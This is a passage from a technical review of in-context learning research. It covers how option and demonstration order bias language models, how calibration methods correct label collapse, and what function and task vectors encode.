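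Decision models are much more sensitive to order. A decision model reads a question and a list of options, then returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Developers use such models to route documents or choose an agent's next action. In Song and colleagues' experiment, reordering the options changed the answers of Jev, a commercial decision model, about 26 percentage points more often than repetition did.

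Twelve imitations of Jev gave the same answer in all eight repetitions on at least 92 per cent of questions. But 23 to 64 per cent of their initially correct answers became wrong in at least one other order. A developer who tests such a model by repeating identical prompts would wrongly conclude that it is reliable.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, studied how order sensitivity changes with the number of options. They counted a question as right only if the model answered it correctly in every order they tried, and divided this score by the model's average accuracy. On a set of customer requests, this ratio was 97.8 per cent for OpenAI's Decisions API with 4 options and 44.2 per cent with all 151.

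Part of this drop may come from the test itself, because the number of orders tested equalled the number of options. Suppose each additional order independently produces an error with probability ε. The share of accuracy that survives K orders is then (1 − ε)^(K − 1). A share of 97.8 per cent with 4 orders implies that ε is 0.74 per cent. With 151 orders and the same ε, only 33 per cent would survive, which is less than the API kept. Real errors cluster on hard questions, so they are not independent, but the calculation shows that the score can fall this far without errors becoming more likely in each order.

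Song and colleagues used eight orders throughout, which avoids this problem. On a set of legal questions, Jev changed its answer on about 21 per cent of those with 4 options and about 70 per cent of those with 32. The six language models also changed more answers with 32 options than with 4. But the questions with 32 options were different from those with 4, so the number of options may not be the only cause.

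Errors also accumulate over a series of decisions. Liu and colleagues tested models on web tasks with at least five steps. Mammoth, a 27-billion-parameter decision model, kept 88.8 per cent of its average success at the first step and 53.8 per cent by the fifth. This is close to the 55 per cent that would remain if each of the five steps independently kept 88.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues removed the effect of option order entirely by changing the model so that no option comes before another. Every option starts at the same position, and its tokens attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to the other options. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, this lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points without retraining and did not lower it when they trained the model this way. Calibration and training on reshuffled options had little effect. Applied to demonstrations,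 the same change would have the drawback of Batch-ICL, because the model could no longer compare examples.

### Consistency on easy questions

Even the best models are inconsistent on simple tasks, which suggests that sensitivity is not only a matter of difficulty. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

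Some drop in score is unavoidable under the stricter rule, since a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent tries all right only 89 per cent of the time. The exam also isn't a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four tries. The stricter score combines repetition with changes to the question, so it doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the prompt.

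Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. Each of twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered at least 98.5 per cent of the families correctly at least once, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 per cent.

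## Whether the bias is the same for every query

Subtracting an offset fully corrects a prompt's bias only if that bias is the same for every query. Any variation between queries, called an interaction, remains after the subtraction. Models that give every query the same label are a good test case, because a single subtraction should correct them if their bias is constant. Guo and Yuan ran this test in their October 2026 study of label collapse.

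### When every query gets the same label

Five models with 8 to 9 billion weights classified film reviews by sentiment or short texts by safety, using 20 pairs of label words that ranged from "positive" and "negative" to "circle" and "square". Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 generate text from left to right. The other three, all from the LLaDA family, are diffusion language models, which start from blank positions and fill them in over several passes.

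Guo and Yuan arranged the same demonstrations in four ways: alternating between the classes, grouped by class, in blocks of up to three, and shuffled. When the number of demonstrations was even, half came from each class, so majority label bias couldn't explain why a model predicted one label more often. Each condition had 200 queries.

The bias depended heavily on the label words. Ten of the label pairs used the same reviews, so only the words differed. With eight alternating demonstrations, the original LLaDA model split its answers almost evenly between "strong" and "weak", but when the labels were "fast" and "slow" it answered "fast" every time. The worst pair was "circle" and "square", for which the models answered "circle" more than 80 per cent of the time in 170 of 172 conditions with at least four demonstrations.

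The order of the demonstrations could reverse which label the models favoured. With "ancient" and "modern" as labels and alternating demonstrations, three of the models answered "ancient" at least 93 per cent of the time. When the demonstrations were grouped by class, all five answered "modern" at least 83 per cent of the time. The bias therefore depends on the whole prompt, and a user can't determine it from the label words alone.

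### What the margins add to the accuracy

A collapsed model and a model that guesses both score 50 per cent on a balanced test, but their margins differ. The table shows the margins of three hypothetical models on two positive and two negative reviews.

| Model | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Accuracy | Accuracy after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | +1, −1 | +1, −1 | 50% | 50% |
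| Collapsed, with signal | +5, +4 | +2, +1 | 50% | 100% |
| Collapsed, without signal | +4, +2 | +4, +2 | 50% | 50% |

The guessing model's margins fall on both sides of zero, while the collapsed models' margins are all above zero. Seeing this difference doesn't require the correct labels. Guo and Yuan found that when the average margin was above 3 or below −3, the model's written answers had collapsed 92.5 per cent of the time. This rule caught 84.7 per cent of all collapses.

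Telling the two collapsed models apart requires labels. Both have a mean margin of +3, but only one ranks positive reviews above negative ones.

### Where the lean comes from

Guo and Yuan also measured each model's margins with no demonstrations in the prompt. Of the 100 combinations of a model and a word pair, 45 typically collapsed once there were four or more demonstrations. In 33 of these 45, or 73 per cent, the margin without demonstrations already leaned in the direction of the collapse. Chance would give about half. When that lean was stronger than one unit, it matched the direction of the collapse in 24 of 29 cases.

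Word frequency doesn't seem to be the reason. In the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the models collapsed towards the more common word only 7 times. This differs from the common token bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

Demonstrations can also create a bias or reverse one. One of the diffusion models, iLLaDA, leaned towards "safe" without demonstrations. With four or more, it answered "unsafe" to every query in all 51 conditions. In a follow-up that used four news topics as labels instead of two labels, the label favoured without demonstrations matched the one that answers later collapsed to in only 33 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

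The last demonstration also had an unexpected effect. In several combinations of model and word pair, the models favoured a label less when it came last, and the lean shifted back and forth as the number of alternating demonstrations went from even to odd. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* reports a similar "anti-recency bias" in Qwen2.5 models. A correction that assumed the recency bias of the early GPT-3 models would make these answers worse.

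### The repair test

For the repair test, Guo and Yuan used 86 conditions with eight demonstrations: 45 that had collapsed and 41 that were healthy. These are not the same 45 as above. They tried several corrections, each subtracting a different reference point from the margin.

| Correction | What it subtracts | Collapsed conditions rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | margin of "N/A" and similar inputs | 16 of 45 |
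| Domain-context | margin of random words from the task | 16 of 45 |
| Pointwise mutual information | margin of the same query without demonstrations | 4 of 45 |
| Batch | mean margin of the test queries | 45 of 45 |

Pointwise mutual information measures how much one piece of information raises the probability of another. Here it is the amount by which the demonstrations raise the log-odds of a label for a given query:

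corrected m(x) = m(x, with demonstrations) − m(x, without demonstrations)

This method subtracts a different amount for each query, so it isn't an offset correction. It removes anything the model could work out from the query alone, but keeps any bias that the demonstrations add. It repaired only 4 collapsed conditions and damaged 5 of the 41 healthy ones, while contextual calibration damaged 2 of them.

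Contextual calibration usually failed because its correction was too small. In the 38 most severe collapses, the margin on empty inputs always favored the same answer as the margin on real queries. If the margin averages +6 on real queries and is +3 on "N/A", for example, subtracting leaves an average of +3 and the model is still collapsed. Guo and Yuan divided the size of the empty-input margin by the size of the mean real-query margin. Contextual calibration never rebalanced the answers when this ratio was below 0.55 (0 of 18 conditions), but did in four of five conditions when it was 0.8 or above.

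The bias on an empty input is therefore often smaller than the bias on a real review. The gap can also widen with more demonstrations. For LLaDA with "positive" and "negative", contextual calibration worked with up to 16 demonstrations, but with 24 the model again predicted "positive" every time.

Subtracting the mean almost guarantees balance, so batch calibration's perfect score does not prove that the bias was the same for every query, although Guo and Yuan interpret it as proof. Some margins must lie above the average and some below it, and a condition counted as balanced if neither label got 80 per cent or more of the answers. All three invented models above pass this test after the subtraction, including the two that are still guessing. A model that ranked every negative review above every positive one would also pass, even though all its answers would be wrong.

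Batch calibration restored accuracy in 36 of the 45 conditions. It subtracts the same offset from every query's margin, which doesn't change their order. In these 36 conditions, the margins must therefore have already separated the classes, and the offset had hidden this. This is good evidence that a large shared offset causes most collapses, but it doesn't show that the bias was identical for every query. Only 25 of the 36 reached 89 per cent accuracy, and the other 11 may have had a weaker signal, a bias that varied between queries, or both.

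In the remaining nine conditions, Guo and Yuan found no information about the query in the centred margins. In eight of the nine, none of the other corrections they tried worked either. These conditions resemble the third invented model, whose margins vary but not with the class. The model may never have learned which word stands for which class, leaving no signal to recover. Or this prompt may have cancelled a signal that appears under other arrangements, which would be an interaction. To find out which, one could reorder the demonstrations and check whether the model then separates the classes.

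The recovery rate was somewhat lower with three new word pairs. Batch calibration rebalanced all 298 collapsed conditions but brought accuracy to 70 per cent or more in only 207 (69 per cent). With four news topics, batch calibration rebalanced 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration rebalanced only 49.

Guo and Yuan's test also favours the offset view because of the cases it includes. It covers only collapsed conditions, where one label dominates, and a large offset produces that pattern. An interaction that shifts some reviews towards one label and others towards the other can ruin accuracy while the answers stay balanced, so the test would exclude such a condition.

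### Fitting a scale as well as an offset

A correction can go beyond subtraction if it also multiplies the margin by a number. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, call their version Supervised Calibration. One label serves as the reference, and m_c(x) is the log-odds of label c over it. The corrected log-odds are

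L_c(x) = w_c m_c(x) + b_c

Setting every w_c to 1 gives the usual subtraction. A negative w_c reverses the model's preference. In order 3 of the invented table near the start, the positive query had a margin of −0.5 and the negative one +0.5. No offset can correct both answers, but multiplying both margins by −1 does.

Fitting w and b requires labelled examples, which the method takes from the prompt. With four demonstrations, it can put two in the prompt and use the other two as queries with known answers. There are 12 ways to choose and order two demonstrations out of four, and each leaves two queries, so the four examples yield 24 training cases. These cases are far from independent, however, because they reuse the same four texts.

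The method then chooses the values of w and b that minimise

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ · (disagreement between prompts)

The first term is ordinary logistic regression on the model's log-odds. The second uses cross-entropy in both directions to penalise corrections that give the same text different probabilities when the demonstrations or their order change. Gundem and colleagues set λ to 10 throughout.

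A further constraint keeps the correction close to the model's original answers. It requires the average of w_c / √(w_c² + b_c²) over the labels to be at least τ. This fraction is the cosine of the angle between the correction (b_c, w_c) and the direction (0, 1), which leaves the answers unchanged. The permitted angle depends on the model's accuracy on the held-out demonstrations. With two classes, it is 20 degrees if the accuracy is at least 90 per cent, 45 degrees between 70 and 90 per cent, 90 degrees between 50 and 70 per cent, and 180 degrees below 50 per cent.

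With two classes and a positive w, the cut-off is at −b/w, so it can move by at most 0.36 at 20 degrees and at most 1 at 45 degrees. The correction can make w negative only if the model gets fewer than half of the held-out demonstrations right.

### Results of Supervised Calibration

Gundem and colleagues tested three chat models with 7 billion weights on nine classification tasks. The table gives the average macro-F1 with eight demonstrations.

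| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 | 60.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 | 68.7 |
| Mistral | 61.9 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 72.8 |

Supervised Calibration beat batch calibration in 14 of 15 comparisons on tasks with three to six classes, but in only 6 of 12 on tasks with two classes, a difference that the averages don't show. One reason to expect this is that with two classes, w·m + b has the same sign as m + b/w whenever w is positive, so an offset alone can produce the same answers as a scale and an offset together. The scale can matter only if it is negative, or if it changes how much each prompt counts when the method averages its predictions over several sets of demonstrations. With more classes, each label has its own scale, which changes how the labels compare with one another.

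The largest gain was on SST-5, the five-level sentiment task. Qwen2's accuracy was 24.3 per cent without correction, and the three subtraction methods barely changed it. Supervised Calibration raised it to 43.5 per cent. When Gundem and colleagues fixed the scale at 1 and fitted only the offsets, accuracy was 22.3 per cent, so the gain on this task depended on the scale.

They attribute it to a reversed decision boundary. For "negative" against "very negative", the average fitted values were w = −0.19 and b = −1.29. With these values, the correction chooses "negative" only if the model's own log-odds for it are below −6.8. This looks more like a correction that chooses "very negative" in most cases, largely regardless of the model's preference between the two labels, than like a reversal.

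On the same task, contextual calibration raised Llama 2's accuracy from 23.1 to 50.1 per cent and Mistral's from 23.1 to 54.2 per cent, both higher than with Supervised Calibration. Supervised Calibration still had a higher macro-F1, because its answers covered the five levels more evenly. An offset alone therefore recovered a lot of accuracy in two of the three models.

The batch calibration in this comparison may also be weaker than the one in the repair test. Gundem and colleagues averaged each label's probability over the queries, while Guo and Yuan averaged the log-odds. If a label has a probability of 0.001 on nine queries and 0.9 on the tenth, its average probability is 0.09, which gives log-odds of about −2.3, while the average of its log-odds is −6.0. Averaging probabilities can therefore let a few confident answers hide a strong bias against a label on most queries.

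The fit is unreliable when there are few labelled examples. With four demonstrations, Supervised Calibration had the highest average macro-F1 but not the highest accuracy for any of the three models. Its accuracy for Qwen2 was 70.6 per cent, compared with 74.7 for batch calibration. On tweets labelled as hateful or not, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 56.9 to 42.3 per cent, as one would expect if the four examples sometimes led it to reverse a roughly correct boundary.

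The method is also slow because it averages over many sets of demonstrations. With eight demonstrations and six sets of each size, fitting took 490 seconds, and 256 queries then took 260 seconds instead of 11.

Even a perfectly fitted scale can correct an interaction only if the bias grows or shrinks in proportion to the margin. If a prompt gives a positive and a negative review the same margin, any correction that uses only the margin must give both the same label.

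### An offset for each prompt

When a system retrieves new demonstrations for every query, each prompt has its own offset, so the bias can appear to depend on the query even if it would be constant across queries under any one prompt. Surprise Calibration is designed to predict this offset from the demonstrations.

It treats the model as a learner that revises its expectations about the labels after each demonstration. At the point where the label of demonstration j is about to appear, the model already has a probability for every label. The surprise is

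−log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, earlier demonstrations)

In tests on four tasks, *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* added one new example at a time to a fixed set of demonstrations. The more surprising the new label was, the further the model's general expectation moved towards it. Surprise is the negative natural log of the probability the model gave the label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a surprise of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

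For each demonstration, the method records the surprise of the correct label as a positive number and the log-probabilities of the other labels, which are negative. A small recurrent network reads these numbers in sequence and produces one adjustment for each label:

corrected log p(y | x, D) = log p(y | x, D) + a_y(D)

The adjustment depends on the demonstrations D but not on the query x, so the method still subtracts the same offset for every query with those demonstrations. Once the network is trained, a new prompt needs no extra runs of the model, but training requires labelled questions in addition to the demonstrations.

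With three retrieved demonstrations, Surprise Calibration raised the average accuracy over eight tasks from 74.1 to 78.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights, and from 77.4 to 81.0 for the 7-billion-weight version. Batch calibration, which used one offset for all prompts, reached 76.5 and 78.8. Some of Surprise Calibration's advantage over batch calibration may come from its labelled data, since linear probe calibration, an older method that used the same number of labelled questions to fit one correction for all prompts, reached 76.8 and 79.6.

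When batch calibration estimated a separate offset for every prompt, it scored 76.0 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for a shared offset. The evidence that offsets need to vary between prompts is therefore mixed. The size of the surprise also mattered little on some tasks. When the method kept only the signs of the surprise values, accuracy fell by less than one point on SST-2, MRPC and QNLI and rose by 0.7 points on MNLI.

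### A calibrator for unseen models and tasks

Bhatt and Ivanova found that offsets rarely carry over from one model or task to another. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) instead transfer a general rule for judging a model from its performance on the demonstrations. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a transformer with 0.6 million weights. For each demonstration, it receives the model's two highest label probabilities, whether the model's previous prediction was right, and the probability the model gave the previous correct label. It uses this record to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the query is right.

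CalibFormer calibrates in the statistical sense, meaning that it aims to make the model's confidence accurate. It multiplies the scores of all labels by one positive number, chosen so that the top probability equals the estimated chance that the answer is right. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 95 per cent and CalibFormer estimates a 70 per cent chance that this is correct. The log-odds must shrink from 2.94 to 0.85, so the multiplier is 0.29. The answer is still "positive", because multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change which label scores highest.

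Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three models and ten tasks, then tested it on four other models and eight other tasks. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and from 12.2 to 4.5 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Fitting a single multiplier to each prompt's demonstrations already reduced Phi-4-mini's gap to 9.1 points.

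CalibFormer does transfer across models, but it does not remove prompt-induced bias. For a collapsed model on a balanced test, the best it could do is lower the confidence to about 50 per cent, which would warn the user but not correct any answers.

Dhar and colleagues also tried the method of Jang and colleagues, which subtracts an offset estimated from held-out demonstrations, and Phi-4-mini's gap grew from 25.7 to 27.8 points. They warn that subtraction can do further harm when the demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the query. Such demonstrations often belong to the query's own class, so a lean towards their label may be correct.

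### Retrieved examples in fault diagnosis

Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, compare calibration with retrieval on a benchmark for diagnosing computer faults. They gave two models, with 14 and 22 billion weights, short extracts from system logs, half of them normal and half showing a fault. The prompt had no examples, two fixed examples, or the three most similar past incidents with their labels. The two models, three kinds of prompt and four sets of logs made 24 configurations. They called a configuration degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15 per cent or more than 85 per cent of the extracts as faults.

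| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Contextual calibration reduced the imbalance in prompts without examples, so part of that imbalance comes from an offset that also appears on empty inputs. But calibration also unbalanced two previously balanced configurations with retrieved examples.

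The result for batch calibration is odd, because the method rebalanced every collapsed condition in Guo and Yuan's test. If the average was taken over the same extracts, more than 85 per cent of them can fall on one side of it only if the rest are, on average, at least 5.7 times as far from it on the other side. A few extracts must then have had scores very different from the rest, which makes the average a poor estimate of a shared offset.

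Patel and colleagues conclude that correcting a fixed preference for one label doesn't reproduce the benefit of retrieval. Their figures support this for balance, but they don't report accuracy after calibration, so we can't tell whether the corrected answers were any better. Besides removing a bias, retrieval gives the model a similar past incident with its label, which is evidence about the answer. The benchmark never retrieves the query itself, but system logs are repetitive, and Patel and colleagues don't rule out near-duplicates whose labels the model could copy.

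## Whether the isolated shift carries the task alone

Methods that store a latent shift, or train it into an adapter, separate the demonstrations from the query, but they don't necessarily separate the task from the bias. For example, the shift from sixteen labelled reviews may contain the rule for judging a review along with a bias towards one label, a dependence on the prompt's layout, and details of particular reviews.

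### What WILDA's student can copy

Jukić and Šnajder train WILDA's student to match its teacher's probabilities, so the student can learn biases from the demonstrations along with the task. Reshuffling the demonstrations, as WILDA-S does, can average out the effects of their order, but not a bias that is the same in every order. In the earlier example of a negative review, averaging over margins of +0.5 and −1.5 gave the right answer. If a constant bias towards the word "positive" adds one unit to each margin, they become +1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to probabilities of 82 and 38 per cent for "positive". The student learns the average, 60 per cent, and mislabels the review.

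The template and the label words also stay the same throughout training. WILDA-R, a variant that draws new demonstrations from a larger pool before each pass, lets the student average over the choice of examples too, but still uses only one template and one set of label words. With Llama 3, its results also varied more from run to run than those of WILDA-S on eight of nine tasks.

The method suggests that the student copies a constant bias, but Jukić and Šnajder report only scores and their deviations, not how often the student chose each label or how it performed under a second template. Their transfer tests come closest to testing this, because the answers are "Yes" or "No" in QNLI and "True" or "False" in RTE. An adapter trained on either task raised Llama 3's zero-shot accuracy on the other by about 7 points. If each test used the target task's own question, the adapter must have learned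 more than a preference for particular words. But it could still have learned a bias towards the affirmative answer, which could carry over from "Yes" to "True".

Work on other student–teacher methods makes the inference plausible. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that a student trained to match its teacher's outputs can inherit persistent errors even when data is abundant. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), many students relied more on spurious correlations than their teachers did. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a set-up much like WILDA's to create biased models on purpose. The teacher's prompt contains a preference, and the student is trained to match the teacher without that prompt.

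*PCoreSet* (2025) has a formula for this inheritance, in work on models that handle images and text. Suppose the student's training target is a mixture of the true label e, with weight λ, and the teacher's prediction. If the teacher's predictions cluster around μ, the student's cluster around

λe + (1 − λ)μ

Training on true labels moves the student away from the teacher's biases. WILDA uses no true labels for its training queries, so λ is zero and the target is μ. The student's ability to correct scattered errors would not remove a bias that affects most queries. A direct test would compare the average margins of teacher and student on a balanced set of queries, then repeat the comparison with other label words and another template.

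Jukić and Šnajder tested what an adapter stores, and the result counts against a clean separation. They trained each adapter on one demonstration, then prompted the student to repeat that demonstration, which had never been in its prompt. For a review that praised a superb performance in a middling film, the student produced a close paraphrase with the right label. Across seven datasets, the average similarity between original and reconstruction ranged from 0.80 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, but the paper gives no score for unrelated sentences as a comparison.

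They take this as evidence that the adapter stores task information faithfully. But nobody could reconstruct a particular review knowing only that the task is sentiment, so the adapter also stored the example. An adapter trained on sixteen reshuffled demonstrations may retain less of each one.

### Function vectors for one task in different formats

Function vectors allow a more direct test, because researchers can extract a vector for the same task from prompts in different formats and compare the results. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did this for seven relations: antonyms, synonyms, categories, cause and effect, translation, past tenses and plurals. They presented each relation in three formats, as open-ended questions in English and in French and as multiple-choice questions in English. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format,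 1,050 in all, on two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and two of Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

The function vectors were built from attention heads chosen by the causal method of Todd and colleagues, except that each head's effect on the answer was averaged over all three formats.

They also used representational similarity analysis to look for heads that represent the relation in the same way in every format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then correlated these similarities with a table that has a 1 for every pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores high if its output for French antonyms resembles its output for multiple-choice antonyms more than its output for French plurals.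 They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90 across seven relations. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation but still reflected format somewhat, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a type of question. Function vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts called for a word instead of a letter.

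Part of the contrast was inevitable, since Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads for having this property on the same prompts. Near-orthogonality also doesn't show whether the formats share a representation of the relation. Suppose a function vector is the sum of two orthogonal parts, one for format and one for relation, and the format part accounts for 90 per cent of its squared length. Two relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, close to the figure for Llama. If the format parts of open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are orthogonal, the same relation in both formats has a cosine of only 0.1, even though its relation part is identical.

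The geometry shows that format dominates the function vector. Opiełka and colleagues go further and infer that no linear method could read a format-free representation of the relation from these heads. One could test this by subtracting each format's average vector and comparing what remains.

The two methods selected almost entirely different heads. The table shows how many heads their top 5, top 20 and top 100 lists have in common. The last column gives the overlap expected between two random lists of 100, calculated from the number of heads in each model.

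| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The longer lists overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so the two groups are related. Both kinds of head lie in similar layers, which probably explains some of the overlap. But the strongest heads, which the vectors are built from, differ between the two groups.

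### The "salty" example

Opiełka and colleagues then tested how the vectors affect a model's answers. They wrote prompts with three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and a query. The models usually continue with translation. Adding an antonym vector to the hidden state of the last token should make them give the antonym instead.

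When the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, after an antonym vector was added.

| Vector | From English prompts | From French prompts | From multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | opening bracket +53 |
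| Concept | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The function vector from English prompts worked best in the matching format. The function vector from French prompts made "su" and "dou" more likely, which begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", so it encoded both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the opening bracket before the answer letter more likely. The concept vector favoured "sweet" in all three cases.

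The pattern for "salty" was similar across relations and models. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, but often lost them when the formats differed, especially with multiple choice. Concept vectors had smaller effects that varied less. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed answers towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts, so they seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language. In a separate test on Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English prompts led the model to the Spanish antonym, so the language came from the prompt rather than the vector.

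Concept vectors, however, had almost no effect on a prompt without demonstrations. They can strengthen a relation that the prompt already shows, but they can't replace the demonstrations, which is what function vectors are mainly used for.

The causal method might have missed the concept heads because it moved outputs between prompts of the same format, so Opiełka and colleagues repeated it across formats in Llama 3.1 70B. The top five heads again included some of the original function-vector heads but no concept heads. The result is less certain for multiple choice, where no head's output from an open-ended prompt raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02 on average.

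In the other direction, a head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by up to 0.23. These outputs therefore probably contain some information about the relation that works in both formats, even though the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

The models thus have a largely format-free representation of the relation, but it isn't what mainly drives their answers. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it, or that the concept heads may be a backup that normally has little influence. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and they replaced one head at a time, which can overlook heads that have the same function.

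### How the demonstrations add up, and how order enters

A function vector can also depend on the order of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a separate function vector v for each prompt instead of averaging over many. They then restricted attention so that the last token could draw only on the query and one demonstration, which gave a vector vᵢ for the demonstration in position i. The full vector was close to a weighted sum:

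v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ

The weights were fitted over a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt, regardless of which example is there. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the average cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the actual vector was at least 0.925. Adding the weighted sums to zero-shot prompts recovered most of the accuracy that the actual vectors gave.

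This could explain how recency bias gets into a function vector. Suppose each demonstration's vector also adds one unit in favour of its own label, and the three positions have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 (invented numbers). With two positive demonstrations followed by a negative one, the total is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither label. If the negative one comes first, the total is −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.6, which favours "positive". Wang and colleagues tested mappings such as countries to capitals, so they didn't measure whether the vector favours one of two labels.

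The function-vector heads attended more to recent demonstrations. This preference was clearest when attention between demonstrations was blocked, so that none could draw on earlier ones, and it weakened when that attention was restored. In prompts with ten demonstrations, restoring it moved the centre of the heads' attention about half a position towards the start on nearly all ordinary tasks, and their attention remained evenly spread. With three demonstrations, there was often hardly any change.

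Attention between examples had a different effect in ambiguous prompts. In a past-tense task, "put → put" could also mean that the model should copy the word, while "go → went" rules this out. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts with about two ambiguous examples for every unambiguous one. In one past-tense task, three of the ten examples were unambiguous, so an equal split would give them 30 per cent of the attention. The unambiguous examples received 32 per cent when the examples couldn't attend to one another and 61 per cent when they could.

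This attention can improve a function vector by changing where the heads look, which depends on their attention queries and keys, or by changing what they copy from there, which depends on the values. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking each part from a run with or without attention between examples. Let F(a, b) be the accuracy that the resulting vector gives, where a is 1 if the queries and keys come from the normal run and 0 if they come from the blocked one, and b is the same for the values. The contribution of queries and keys is

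½[F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½[F(1,1) − F(0,1)]

For example, if F(0,0) is 40 per cent, F(1,0) is 60, F(0,1) is 45 and F(1,1) is 70, queries and keys contribute 22.5 points and values contribute 7.5. In the experiments, queries and keys usually contributed more than the values, and their effect was more consistently positive. The values sometimes made the vector worse.

A reusable shift also shouldn't depend much on the query. In most of the ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations mainly determined which examples the heads favoured, while the query affected how much total attention the demonstrations received. The exception was capitalization tasks, where the query had more influence on which examples were favoured.

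These results complicate the case for removing every interaction between demonstrations. Batch-ICL processes each demonstration in a separate run, so it can't give more weight to "go → went" when the other examples are ambiguous. Wang and colleagues studied only simple mappings between words or characters, so this reweighting may work differently in longer tasks.

### A limit on what one vector can express

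A vector could be free of bias and still leave out part of the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector works like a single demonstration blended from the originals. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, demonstrations with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ give an estimate of the task proportional to

W = Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ

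If the blend has weights βᵢ, its input is x* = Σ βᵢxᵢ and its output is y* = Σ βᵢyᵢ, so the estimate becomes

W* = y* x*ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so its output is always a multiple of y*. It can therefore swap a vector only with itself or its opposite. If it turns x into y and y back into x, both are multiples of y*, so y = cx for some number c. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by c² and must return x, so c is 1 or −1.

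Dong and colleagues tested this prediction with tasks that mix a mapping with its inverse. In one, the model switches the case of a letter, so "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Llama model with 7 billion weights, first with ten demonstrations in the prompt and then with a task vector alone.

| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
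| Lower to upper case | 100 / 91 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 55 |
| English to French | 83 / 84 | 82 / 70 | 54 / 35 |
| Verb to "-ing" form | 99 / 95 | 100 / 97 | 80 / 41 |
| Singular to plural | 88 / 78 | 94 / 89 | 76 / 51 |

In the case-changing task, the vector usually led to the right letter but not the right case. It did much better on copying a letter (98 per cent, compared with 100 for the full prompt) and on antonyms (73 per cent, compared with 83). The theory allows these exceptions if copying corresponds to c = 1 and antonyms to c = −1.

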